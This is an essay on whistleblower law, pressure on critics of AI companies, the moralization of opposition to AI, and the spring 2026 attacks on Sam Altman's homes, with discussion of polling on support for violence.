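Most American whistleblower laws protect private-sector employees who report illegal conduct. They fit AI poorly, because a model can be dangerous without anyone breaking the law. California tried to deal with this in SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI systems, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025.

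LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the law's two levels of protection. Any employee is protected when reporting a violation of the law, including a false statement by a large AI company about how it manages catastrophic risks. Only "covered employees", whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when reporting a catastrophic danger if the company has done nothing illegal. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed this group.

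Suppose a company has broken no law, but three people who work for it discover that its new model can help someone make a biological weapon. The first is on the safety team, and SB 53 protects her if she tells the state's attorney general. The second works on making the model run faster. She may not count as a covered employee, since the definition is unclear and a court may have to settle it. The third is a contractor who tests models, and SB 53 does not protect her. The safety researcher would lose her protection if she told a newspaper instead, because the law's text, as published by FindLaw, covers only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company.

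The danger must also be very large. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A model that harmed hundreds of people one at a time would not meet the casualty threshold. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by an AI acting without meaningful human oversight, or an AI that escapes control.

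The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against an employee and up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smaller fine is 0.002% of that revenue. The employee's right to sue is a better deterrent. Once she shows that her report probably contributed to her punishment, the company must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. A court can also block the punishment while the case continues. Luskin (2025) called the law a step forward because it recognises that employees need a secure way to report concerns.

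A dismissal at OpenAI shows why the burden of proof matters. In January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case, and that coworkers draw their own conclusions. SB 53 might not have helped her, since risks to children from a chatbot are unlikely to meet its definition of a catastrophe.

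The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill introduced that May, would go further. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Its main sponsor, the Republican Chuck Grassley, also objects to severance and confidentiality agreements that discourage employees from coming forward. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups that support the bill.

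In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, now extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A broader draft law, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. The earlier bill, the amendment and the draft law were all still proposals that August.

New York's existing law is broader than California's because it covers contractors and a serious danger to even one person. In September 2026 the state's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure website, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

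These laws and bills protect people who report a danger or a crime, but such reports are only a small part of criticism. SB 53 and Grassley's bill would not protect an employee who tells a reporter that she thinks Altman is untrustworthy, or that Anthropic cares too much about its share price.

### Researchers who need the companies

An outside researcher may still depend on an AI company. Advanced models are expensive to run, so she may want free computing time or a grant. To test a model before its release, she needs the company to give her access. And if her subject is AI safety, many of the jobs she might want next are at the companies she studies.

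Retaliation is hard to detect when a company can refuse a critic without giving a reason. If it turns down her request for early access to a model, she can't tell whether it disliked her last article or had too many requests. A university that protects a professor's salary still can't make OpenAI share an unreleased model with her. LawAI notes that SB 53 gives outside evaluators no protection from retaliation, even when they take part in a government investigation.

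Criticising one company should therefore put fewer of a researcher's job prospects at risk than criticising the whole industry. Suppose a doctoral student could apply for ten suitable jobs, two at OpenAI and four at other AI companies. If she attacks OpenAI, she risks losing two of them and may become more attractive to its competitors, whereas arguing that nobody should be building these systems puts six at risk. The numbers are invented, but Markov and Coxon both moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, so dissatisfaction with one company evidently doesn't end a career in the field.

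Established academics have less to lose. The eminent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the right-to-warn letter by name. None of them needs a job reference from OpenAI, so their willingness to speak is poor evidence of what a student or a small testing organisation would dare to say.

No one appears to have surveyed AI researchers about whether they hold back criticism of the companies. In 2022, the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers about the danger of AI, and the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, but AI Impacts did not ask whether they felt free to say so. A future survey could anonymously ask researchers who won company grants, and applicants who narrowly missed out, what they had decided not to publish. If the grant winners had held back more, the money would be a likely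 reason, because the two groups should otherwise be similar.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

An AI company can use the courts to burden even a campaign group that has no company funding or model access to lose. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal orders to hand over information, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's legal fight with Musk, who was trying to stop it from abandoning its nonprofit mission.

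The best-known recipient of an OpenAI subpoena is Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit that had opposed OpenAI's restructuring and helped draft SB 53. Calvin says a sheriff's deputy knocked on his door one evening as he and his wife sat down to dinner. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Calvin received two subpoenas, one for Encode and one for himself. According to Calvin's account in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, OpenAI wanted all his private communications about SB 53.

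Kwon said Encode had sided with Musk early in the lawsuit, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to its competitors. According to The Decoder, he told critics that using a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure and that OpenAI had not sued Calvin or Encode. He also denied that the company had opposed SB 53, saying it had only submitted comments on how to fit the bill with other standards.

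Calvin replied that Musk does not fund Encode, had nothing to do with SB 53 and had never spoken to the group. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics and suggest that Musk was behind them all. He also alleged that OpenAI had asked Newsom to exempt companies that work with the federal government on AI evaluation from SB 53. According to The Decoder, he called this an attempt to "gut" the bill.

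OpenAI's explanation fits its questions about Musk and the groups' funders, but it is a much less convincing reason to ask for private messages about a state AI safety bill. Kwon may sincerely have suspected that a rival was organising the critics, but a subpoena can burden a small organisation whatever the motive.

The subpoena recipients had to find lawyers and search their records. A recipient can ask a judge to narrow or cancel a subpoena, but that also takes a lawyer. Particle News, an aggregator, reports that some recipients said insurers had turned them down. It adds that six of the seven groups had taken no part in the lawsuit, and that some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the tactic.

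Calvin kept quiet about the subpoenas until Newsom had signed SB 53, because he did not want to distract from the bill. He then wrote a post about them that spread widely. OpenAI probably lost more goodwill from the post than it gained in evidence from the subpoenas. It is harder to know whether other groups saw what happened to Encode and chose a different target.

### Work with the companies or condemn them?

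People who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about how to treat the companies building it. Many of them belong to the AI safety community, which tries to prevent such catastrophes, or to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. The two groups overlap, and many of their members work for or with AI companies, so someone who harshly criticizes a company may be attacking a friend's job.

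Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, thinks even the companies' worried employees are too gentle in their criticism. Mowshowitz quotes him as calling the statement "Pacing the Frontier" decent by 2024 standards but adding that "ultimately it's still softpedaling". It opens with the claim that AI could create a much better future but that this isn't guaranteed. Soares compared the industry to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation. He argued that nobody would let them keep the bridge open, or begin a safety notice about it by praising the better commutes.

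Mowshowitz shares most of Soares's fears but defends the wording. He thinks the organisers said about as much as they could without losing signatures. The statement asks governments only to prepare for a slowdown, so people who think it is too early to slow down could still sign. He also thinks the vague phrase "emerging risks" was deliberate and right, because it let people with very different fears agree. Kokotajlo, who had once risked his shares to criticise OpenAI, became more optimistic about the future partly because of the letter.

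The disagreement is about what a mild statement achieves. Soft language is worth accepting to get 1,224 signatures if the statement makes a slowdown easier to arrange later, but it does harm if the statement lets companies look responsible while they continue as before. There is some evidence for each view. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the signatories, wrote that he favoured voluntary steps to slow development as well as binding rules for AI companies, Nolan reports. But OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one on 28 August, a month after the statement came out. Training it was consistent with the statement, which did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and this is more or less what Soares was complaining about.

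Coxon and his former colleagues disagree in a similar way about whether to work at an AI company. He says people at Anthropic understand the danger but believe they must reach superintelligence first because no competitor would be as careful. He urged researchers not to use "it's happening anyway" as a reason to put their heads down. Hubinger and Marks accept much of his description of the danger but have stayed. A safety researcher who leaves gives up her influence over how the company trains its models, and her replacement may be less worried about the danger.

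That argument is reasonable for one researcher but much weaker for an industry. At most one company can be the most responsible, but every company can believe its rivals are worse. Marks says fear of "less responsible" competitors is one reason companies keep building. If so, a careful company may speed up the others even while behaving better than they do.

### The cost of working for an AI company

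Some people think that AI companies' employees should face social penalties for their work, and a few want to make the work disreputable. An engineer at OpenAI may already find that some old friends disapprove. She can win back their approval by criticising the company or leaving it, so their pressure works against her employer's.

Nobody seems to have measured how often social disapproval leads people to turn down jobs at AI companies. The companies do not look short of staff. LinkedIn listed about 5,600 people at Anthropic and 10,500 at OpenAI in July 2026. In September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, which gives recruits a strong financial reason to put up with disapproval.

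Disapproval would have to be very common to leave most jobs unfilled. If a company has 20 qualified applicants for a post and half of them withdraw on moral grounds, it still has ten. But if only two people in the world have the right experience, one refusal makes the post much harder to fill. Moral pressure is therefore more likely to affect the hiring of a few leading researchers than the size of the workforce.

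It may also affect which company people choose. Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's understood the risks well. If worried researchers join Anthropic instead of OpenAI, OpenAI loses some of the employees most likely to object to its decisions, but the industry loses nobody. A survey could test this by asking people who had received offers from several AI companies which ones they refused and why. It should include people who refused every offer, because a survey of current employees would miss them.

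## Moral stigma, threats and violence

A company can satisfy critics of its conduct by changing that conduct. OpenAI, for example, responded to complaints about its exit agreements by dropping its threat to cancel departing employees' shares. But critics who think building advanced AI is wrong in itself can demand only that the company close. They may also disapprove of everyone who works there, including recruiters and cooks. This is stigma, the disgrace people bear for belonging to a group, regardless of what they personally did.

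Stigma can weaken a company's incentive to be careful. A firm can gain approval by being more careful than its rivals when critics judge each company by its conduct, but not when they condemn the whole industry equally. Stigma can also strain critics' personal relationships. Someone who says OpenAI should test its models for longer can probably stay friends with an engineer there, but someone who calls the engineer's work evil may not.

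### Signs of a moral objection

Moralization is when people come to see a matter of taste or prudence as a matter of right and wrong. A man who gave up meat for his heart might eat it again if his doctor told him it was harmless, but a man who thinks killing animals is wrong would not.

Psychologists detect moralization by asking what would change a person's mind. An opponent of AI art shows *consequence insensitivity* if she would still oppose it after learning that it was safe and did a lot of good. She shows *quantity insensitivity* if one AI picture seems as wrong to her as a million, and *universalism* if she thinks AI art is wrong everywhere, even in countries where people accept it. These traits don't make an opinion unreasonable, since most people think about slavery in the same way.

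Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues looked for these signs in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper with four studies. They first analysed 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI used moral language about as much as those about vaccines and genetically modified food, and their use of it rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

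They then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% of participants opposed AI outright, and most of these opponents showed the signs of a moral objection. If that holds for the most unpopular use, somewhere between 22% and 44% of Americans object to it on moral grounds. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found the pattern for AI art, AI companions and legal AI, but not for the fourth use it examined. Inzlicht describes the moralizers as a minority, "despite how loud they are", in his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*

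People who objected morally to one use of AI tended to object to the others. A single underlying attitude explained the answers better than separate worries about art, law and companionship did.

In the last study, the researchers invited some participants back 75 and 573 days later and gave them a task in which using AI would have helped. Participants who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42% less. The long delay makes it unlikely that people invented a moral objection to excuse their behaviour in the task. But some other trait, such as a general dislike of computers, could have produced both the high scores and the low use.

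Answers to the questions about changing one's mind may also look like moral conviction when they reflect distrust. A person who distrusts AI companies may refuse to imagine that AI has turned out safe and beneficial because she can't think of anyone she would believe about it. The studies also concern uses of AI, so they can't show how many people condemn the staff of OpenAI or Google. A pollster could measure that more directly by asking people how they would feel if their daughter took a job at one of these companies.

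### Inzlicht's complaint and the replies

Inzlicht thinks much opposition to AI is a gut feeling that people justify with practical reasons. In his example, a colleague refuses to use AI because of the water it consumes. When someone answers that point, she brings up AI's errors, and then the value of doing the work oneself. The working paper offers some support for his view, since people with moral objections usually gave practical reasons for them.

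The example is weaker evidence than Inzlicht suggests. People often have several reasons for a decision, and someone who turned down a job over the pay, the hours and the commute could reasonably still refuse it if only the commute improved. A better test is whether the woman in the example would change her mind if someone answered all her objections at once, which is roughly what survey respondents were asked.

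More broadly, he advises us to moralize as little as possible and, where we must, to let evidence change our moral views. He points out that many people have condemned homosexuality with the same indifference to whether it harmed anyone. In *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (Oldemburgo de Mello, 2026), his student argues that good rules for AI need critics who ask the right questions, and that the hardest part is getting the fiercest ones to stay and listen. She doesn't want critics to drop their moral views, and notes that people with extreme political opinions are often the best informed.

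Psychologists tested moral and practical arguments against two related technologies, crime surveillance and hiring algorithms, in experiments with a total of 4,756 American adults. Some participants in each experiment saw a control message instead. Both kinds of argument persuaded people. The moral arguments also led people to see the issue more as a matter of right and wrong and made them less willing to compromise, while the practical ones led people to see it less in moral terms. A moral campaign against AI might likewise attract supporters who refuse to compromise, which could suit a group that wants to ban superintelligent AI but hurt one that needs votes for a bill on safety testing.

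Some readers disagreed with the essay in the discussion that followed. One thought critics moralized because the industry hadn't given them a serious hearing, and that moral objections were perhaps the only kind companies couldn't reduce to a technical problem. Another pointed out that the research doesn't compare critics with companies, which may be even harder to persuade to put responsibility before profit. When a reader asked Oldemburgo de Mello whether she wanted systems that stop moralizers from dominating, she said she wanted something closer to the opposite. She explained that AI companies have plenty of money and lobbyists while moralizers have little power, so critics must at least be accurate to be taken seriously.

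Her point about power weakens Inzlicht's case for moralizing as little as possible, because moral refusal is one of the few forms of leverage critics have. Illustrators can't outspend Leading the Future, but thousands of them can refuse to buy, use or excuse a product, and a company can't easily negotiate that refusal away. Refusal works less well when it rests on a claim that turns out to be false, such as an inflated figure for water use.

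### Could disgrace slow the work down?

In 2023 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that moral stigma could delay artificial general intelligence (AGI) more effectively than strict regulation. AGI means AI that can do most of what people can do. In his view, two centuries of stories, from *Frankenstein* to *The Terminator*, have already taught people to fear artificial minds, so a backlash needs only events that connect this fear to daily life. Miller expected these events to include mass unemployment among lawyers, teachers and other professionals, sexual uses of AI that disgust people, and violence committed with the help of AI.

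People would then come to see AI research as evil and the researchers as tainted by it. Friends would avoid them, landlords would refuse to rent to them, and most researchers would move to respectable jobs in fields such as cybersecurity or games. The stigma would spread to investors and the banks, law firms and hardware suppliers that serve AI companies. Governments would find it easy to restrict work that most voters already considered evil. If the stigma took hold in both the United States and China, the two governments could agree on an international ban.

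The argument depends on AI researchers being sensitive to disgrace. Miller himself gives the counterexample of researchers in fields such as behaviour genetics, who have worked under moral suspicion for decades. He thinks those fields attract people who don't mind disapproval, whereas AI researchers are used to admiration. But if stigma drove out the AI researchers who mind disapproval, the field would be left with people who don't. AI companies showed no sign of a staff shortage in 2026. Disapproval also has to come from people whose opinion matters to the researcher, and an engineer in San Francisco may have few friends outside the industry.

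Miller says that global regulation is probably impossible without global stigma, so the stigma would also have to spread to other countries. Opinion of AI companies has worsened in Britain, and The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) describes resistance to data centres from Malaysia to Spain. Chinese opinion, however, is a serious problem for the last part of his argument. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Online surveys in China overrepresent educated city dwellers, but a gap of 44 points is too large to dismiss.

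Even a strong stigma might move AI development elsewhere instead of stopping it. Genetically modified crops are a good comparison, because American headlines treat them as a moral issue about as much as AI. European hostility to these crops changed what farmers there planted but did not end the research. Farmers in the European Union grow hardly any, while more than nine-tenths of American maize and soya is genetically modified. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe.

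Disgrace can help shrink an industry's customer base without ruining the industry, as happened with tobacco. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to under 12% in 2022. Taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free laws caused much of the decline, and they became easier to pass as smoking lost respectability. Yet the decline took more than half a century, and the large cigarette companies still make a profit and attract investors and employees, although few industries are more disliked.

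Miller's examples of success are bans on chemical weapons and human cloning. Governments banned cloning before it had an industry, so there were few workers, shareholders or satisfied customers to defend it. By contrast, about half of American adults already use chatbots. The tobacco case suggests that stigma would affect AI mainly by making laws easier to pass, and much less by depriving companies of staff or money. Those laws could still delay AGI considerably if they limited the training of new models, but only in countries that passed and enforced them.

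### The attacks of spring 2026

Harsh criticism of a company is almost always lawful, and so is refusing to work for it or to socialize with people who do. Harassment is aimed at a person, for example by repeatedly sending them unwanted messages or publishing their home address to frighten them. Violence and threats of violence are crimes. News stories about a "backlash" often cover all of these together.

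On 10 April 2026, a man threw a firebomb at two neighbouring San Francisco houses owned by Sam Altman, setting fire to the top of a gate. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), which gives the FBI's account, identifies the man as Daniel Moreno-Gama and says he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and struck the glass doors with a chair. According to security staff, he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. He was carrying a document that warned of human extinction, said he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors.

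Nobody was injured. State prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama, 20, with offences including the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, which carry sentences of 19 years to life, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Federal prosecutors added charges over explosives and an unregistered weapon. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, said in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that it would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials.

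His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had been having an acute mental health crisis and called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). The judge considered him a danger to the public and kept him in custody. On 5 May he pleaded not guilty, and a judge granted Ward's request for a mental health evaluation, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The prosecutors' claims are allegations, and he is presumed innocent unless convicted.

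Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two people over gunfire near Altman's home. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* (2026) presented the gunfire as a second attack on the house, but the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026) refers to "possible shots fired" and a car driving past a residence. Police booked both suspects for negligent discharge of a firearm, according to The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman's home, days after Molotov attack* (2026). That charge covers careless shooting and doesn't require an intended victim.

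The table also includes two other events. *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* (Counter Extremism Project) reports the shooting in Indianapolis, and *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026) reports the earlier threat to OpenAI.

| Date | What happened | Reported evidence of an anti-AI motive |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | A man threatened OpenAI's San Francisco staff, who sheltered in place | None given |
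| 6 April 2026 | Thirteen bullets hit the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre | A note reading "No Data Centers" |
| 10 April 2026 | Firebombing at Altman's homes, then an attack on OpenAI's headquarters | The document police found on the suspect |
| 12 April 2026 | Gunfire near Altman's home | None established |

Only the firebombing had both an AI executive as its target and clear evidence of a motive. The Indianapolis victim was a local politician, and the note suggests anger about a building project, which may have had little to do with any AI company.

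### Who got the blame

Altman responded with a blog post asking people to tone down their rhetoric against AI. A critical *New Yorker* profile of him had appeared around the same time, so his appeal could also sound like a complaint about the press. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that violence "cannot be the norm for expressing disagreement" about politics or technology.

Some social media users blamed the attack on "AI doomers", people who warn that AI could destroy humanity, and campaign groups including Pause AI and Stop AI faced questions about it. Nolan acknowledged that the suspect's document was about extinction, but argued that a much broader anger over jobs, the environment and harm to teenagers had been building for years. She also thought AI companies had added to this anger by advertising the dangers of their own products. That week a pseudonymous poster, widely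 believed to work at OpenAI, accused the companies of using up public trust in AI "to win minor points against the others".

Critics of AI had discussed the danger of violence long before the attack. Miller wrote in 2023 that violence by activists almost always backfires, because they lose their moral advantage. He later said he wanted enough stigma to pause AI for a few decades, but not so much that researchers or executives got hurt. Someone replied that nobody could control stigma so precisely, and that if an unstable person did something violent, he would be guilty, not the people whose work he had been reading. That is a fair view of guilt, but campaigners can still foresee that some ways of talking make an attack more likely, and choose others.

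### Why polls exaggerate support for violence

No pollster seems to have asked whether violence against AI executives is justified. The closest evidence is a December 2024 Emerson College poll of 1,000 American voters, taken after a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. In that poll, 17% of voters said the killer's actions were acceptable and 68% said they were not. Among voters under 30, 41% called them acceptable, though a group that small would have a wide margin of error.

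Careless answers inflate figures like these. Suppose that 2% of people really think an attack on an executive would be justified, and that 10% of respondents choose "yes" or "no" without reading the question. Half of the careless group will pick "yes", so the poll will report 6.8% support (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50%), more than three times the true figure. The error is this large because true supporters are so few that the careless "yes" answers outnumber theirs. If the public were evenly split, the same carelessness would not change the result.

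Careless answers can also create a false difference between groups. If a quarter of young respondents and a twentieth of older ones answer at random, the poll will show 14% support among the young and about 4% among the old, even though the true figure is 2% in both.

In 2022, the political scientist Sean Westwood and colleagues measured support for partisan violence in four experiments on 4,904 Americans. Earlier estimates were typically 18.5%. When Westwood's team asked about specific acts and allowed for inattentive respondents, their typical estimate was 2.9%. The earlier estimates were higher partly because the questions were vague, since one person may take "violence" to mean a shoving match and another a murder. Nearly everyone in the experiments wanted the attackers charged with a crime, including many who had seemed to approve of the violence.

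A good poll about violence against AI executives would describe a specific attack, check that respondents had read the description, and ask what punishment the attacker deserved. It would probably find very little support for the attack. But even 1% of American adults is more than two million people, and one person can carry out an attack alone.

### Does condemnation lead to violence?

The best evidence that moralization can contribute to violence comes from protests. In 2018 the psychologist Marlon Mooijman and colleagues reported that moral language on Twitter during the 2015 Baltimore protests predicted the number of arrests over the following hours. In their experiments, people who saw an issue in moral terms were more willing to endorse violent protest, especially when they thought others shared their values. Exaggerated headlines about how many people "hate" AI executives could therefore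 do some harm by making angry readers think everyone agrees with them. But people who endorse violent protest in a questionnaire may never attack anyone, and rising tension in the streets could have caused both the tweets and the arrests.

The Soufan Center, a security research group, wrote in May that the most violent online rhetoric about AI had "materialized in the targeting of individuals" over the previous month. The timing is consistent with that claim, but the FBI's complaint describes what Moreno-Gama wrote, not what he had read, so it can't show that other people's rhetoric influenced him. His lawyer said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures. If so, he went from lawful campaigning to an alleged attack, though a mental health crisis could explain the change better than his opinions do.

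Attacks on technologists have historical precedents. CTC Sentinel's *Beyond Misuse* recalls the Luddites, who broke machines from 1811, Theodore Kaczynski, who spent 17 years sending bombs to targets that included computer scientists and geneticists, and the Animal Liberation Front's campaign against university researchers. These cases show that grievances about technology can turn violent, but not how often, because a list of violent cases leaves out unpopular technologies that provoked no attacks.

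Researchers disagree about whether the recent incidents are related. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026), a timeline that includes an anarchist cell's arson attack on a construction site in November 2025, describes a fragmented but converging trend across Europe and North America. The Counter Extremism Project says that the firebombing and the Indianapolis shooting do not by themselves show that a unified movement exists, and that anti-technology extremism has no single ideology. This more cautious view fits the American evidence better, since no public evidence links the suspects in these cases to one another.

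Hostile opinions are almost useless for identifying dangerous people, because about 160 million American adults have little or no confidence in AI companies, and prosecutors have accused one man of trying to kill an AI leader. American law enforcement has nevertheless begun to warn of "anti-tech extremism". The OECD's *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI* (2026) describes surveillance of people who voice concerns about AI, which may infringe their rights. Lubrano, who sees violence spreading, also warns in *A Silent Escalation* (2026) against treating legitimate concerns about technology as a security threat.
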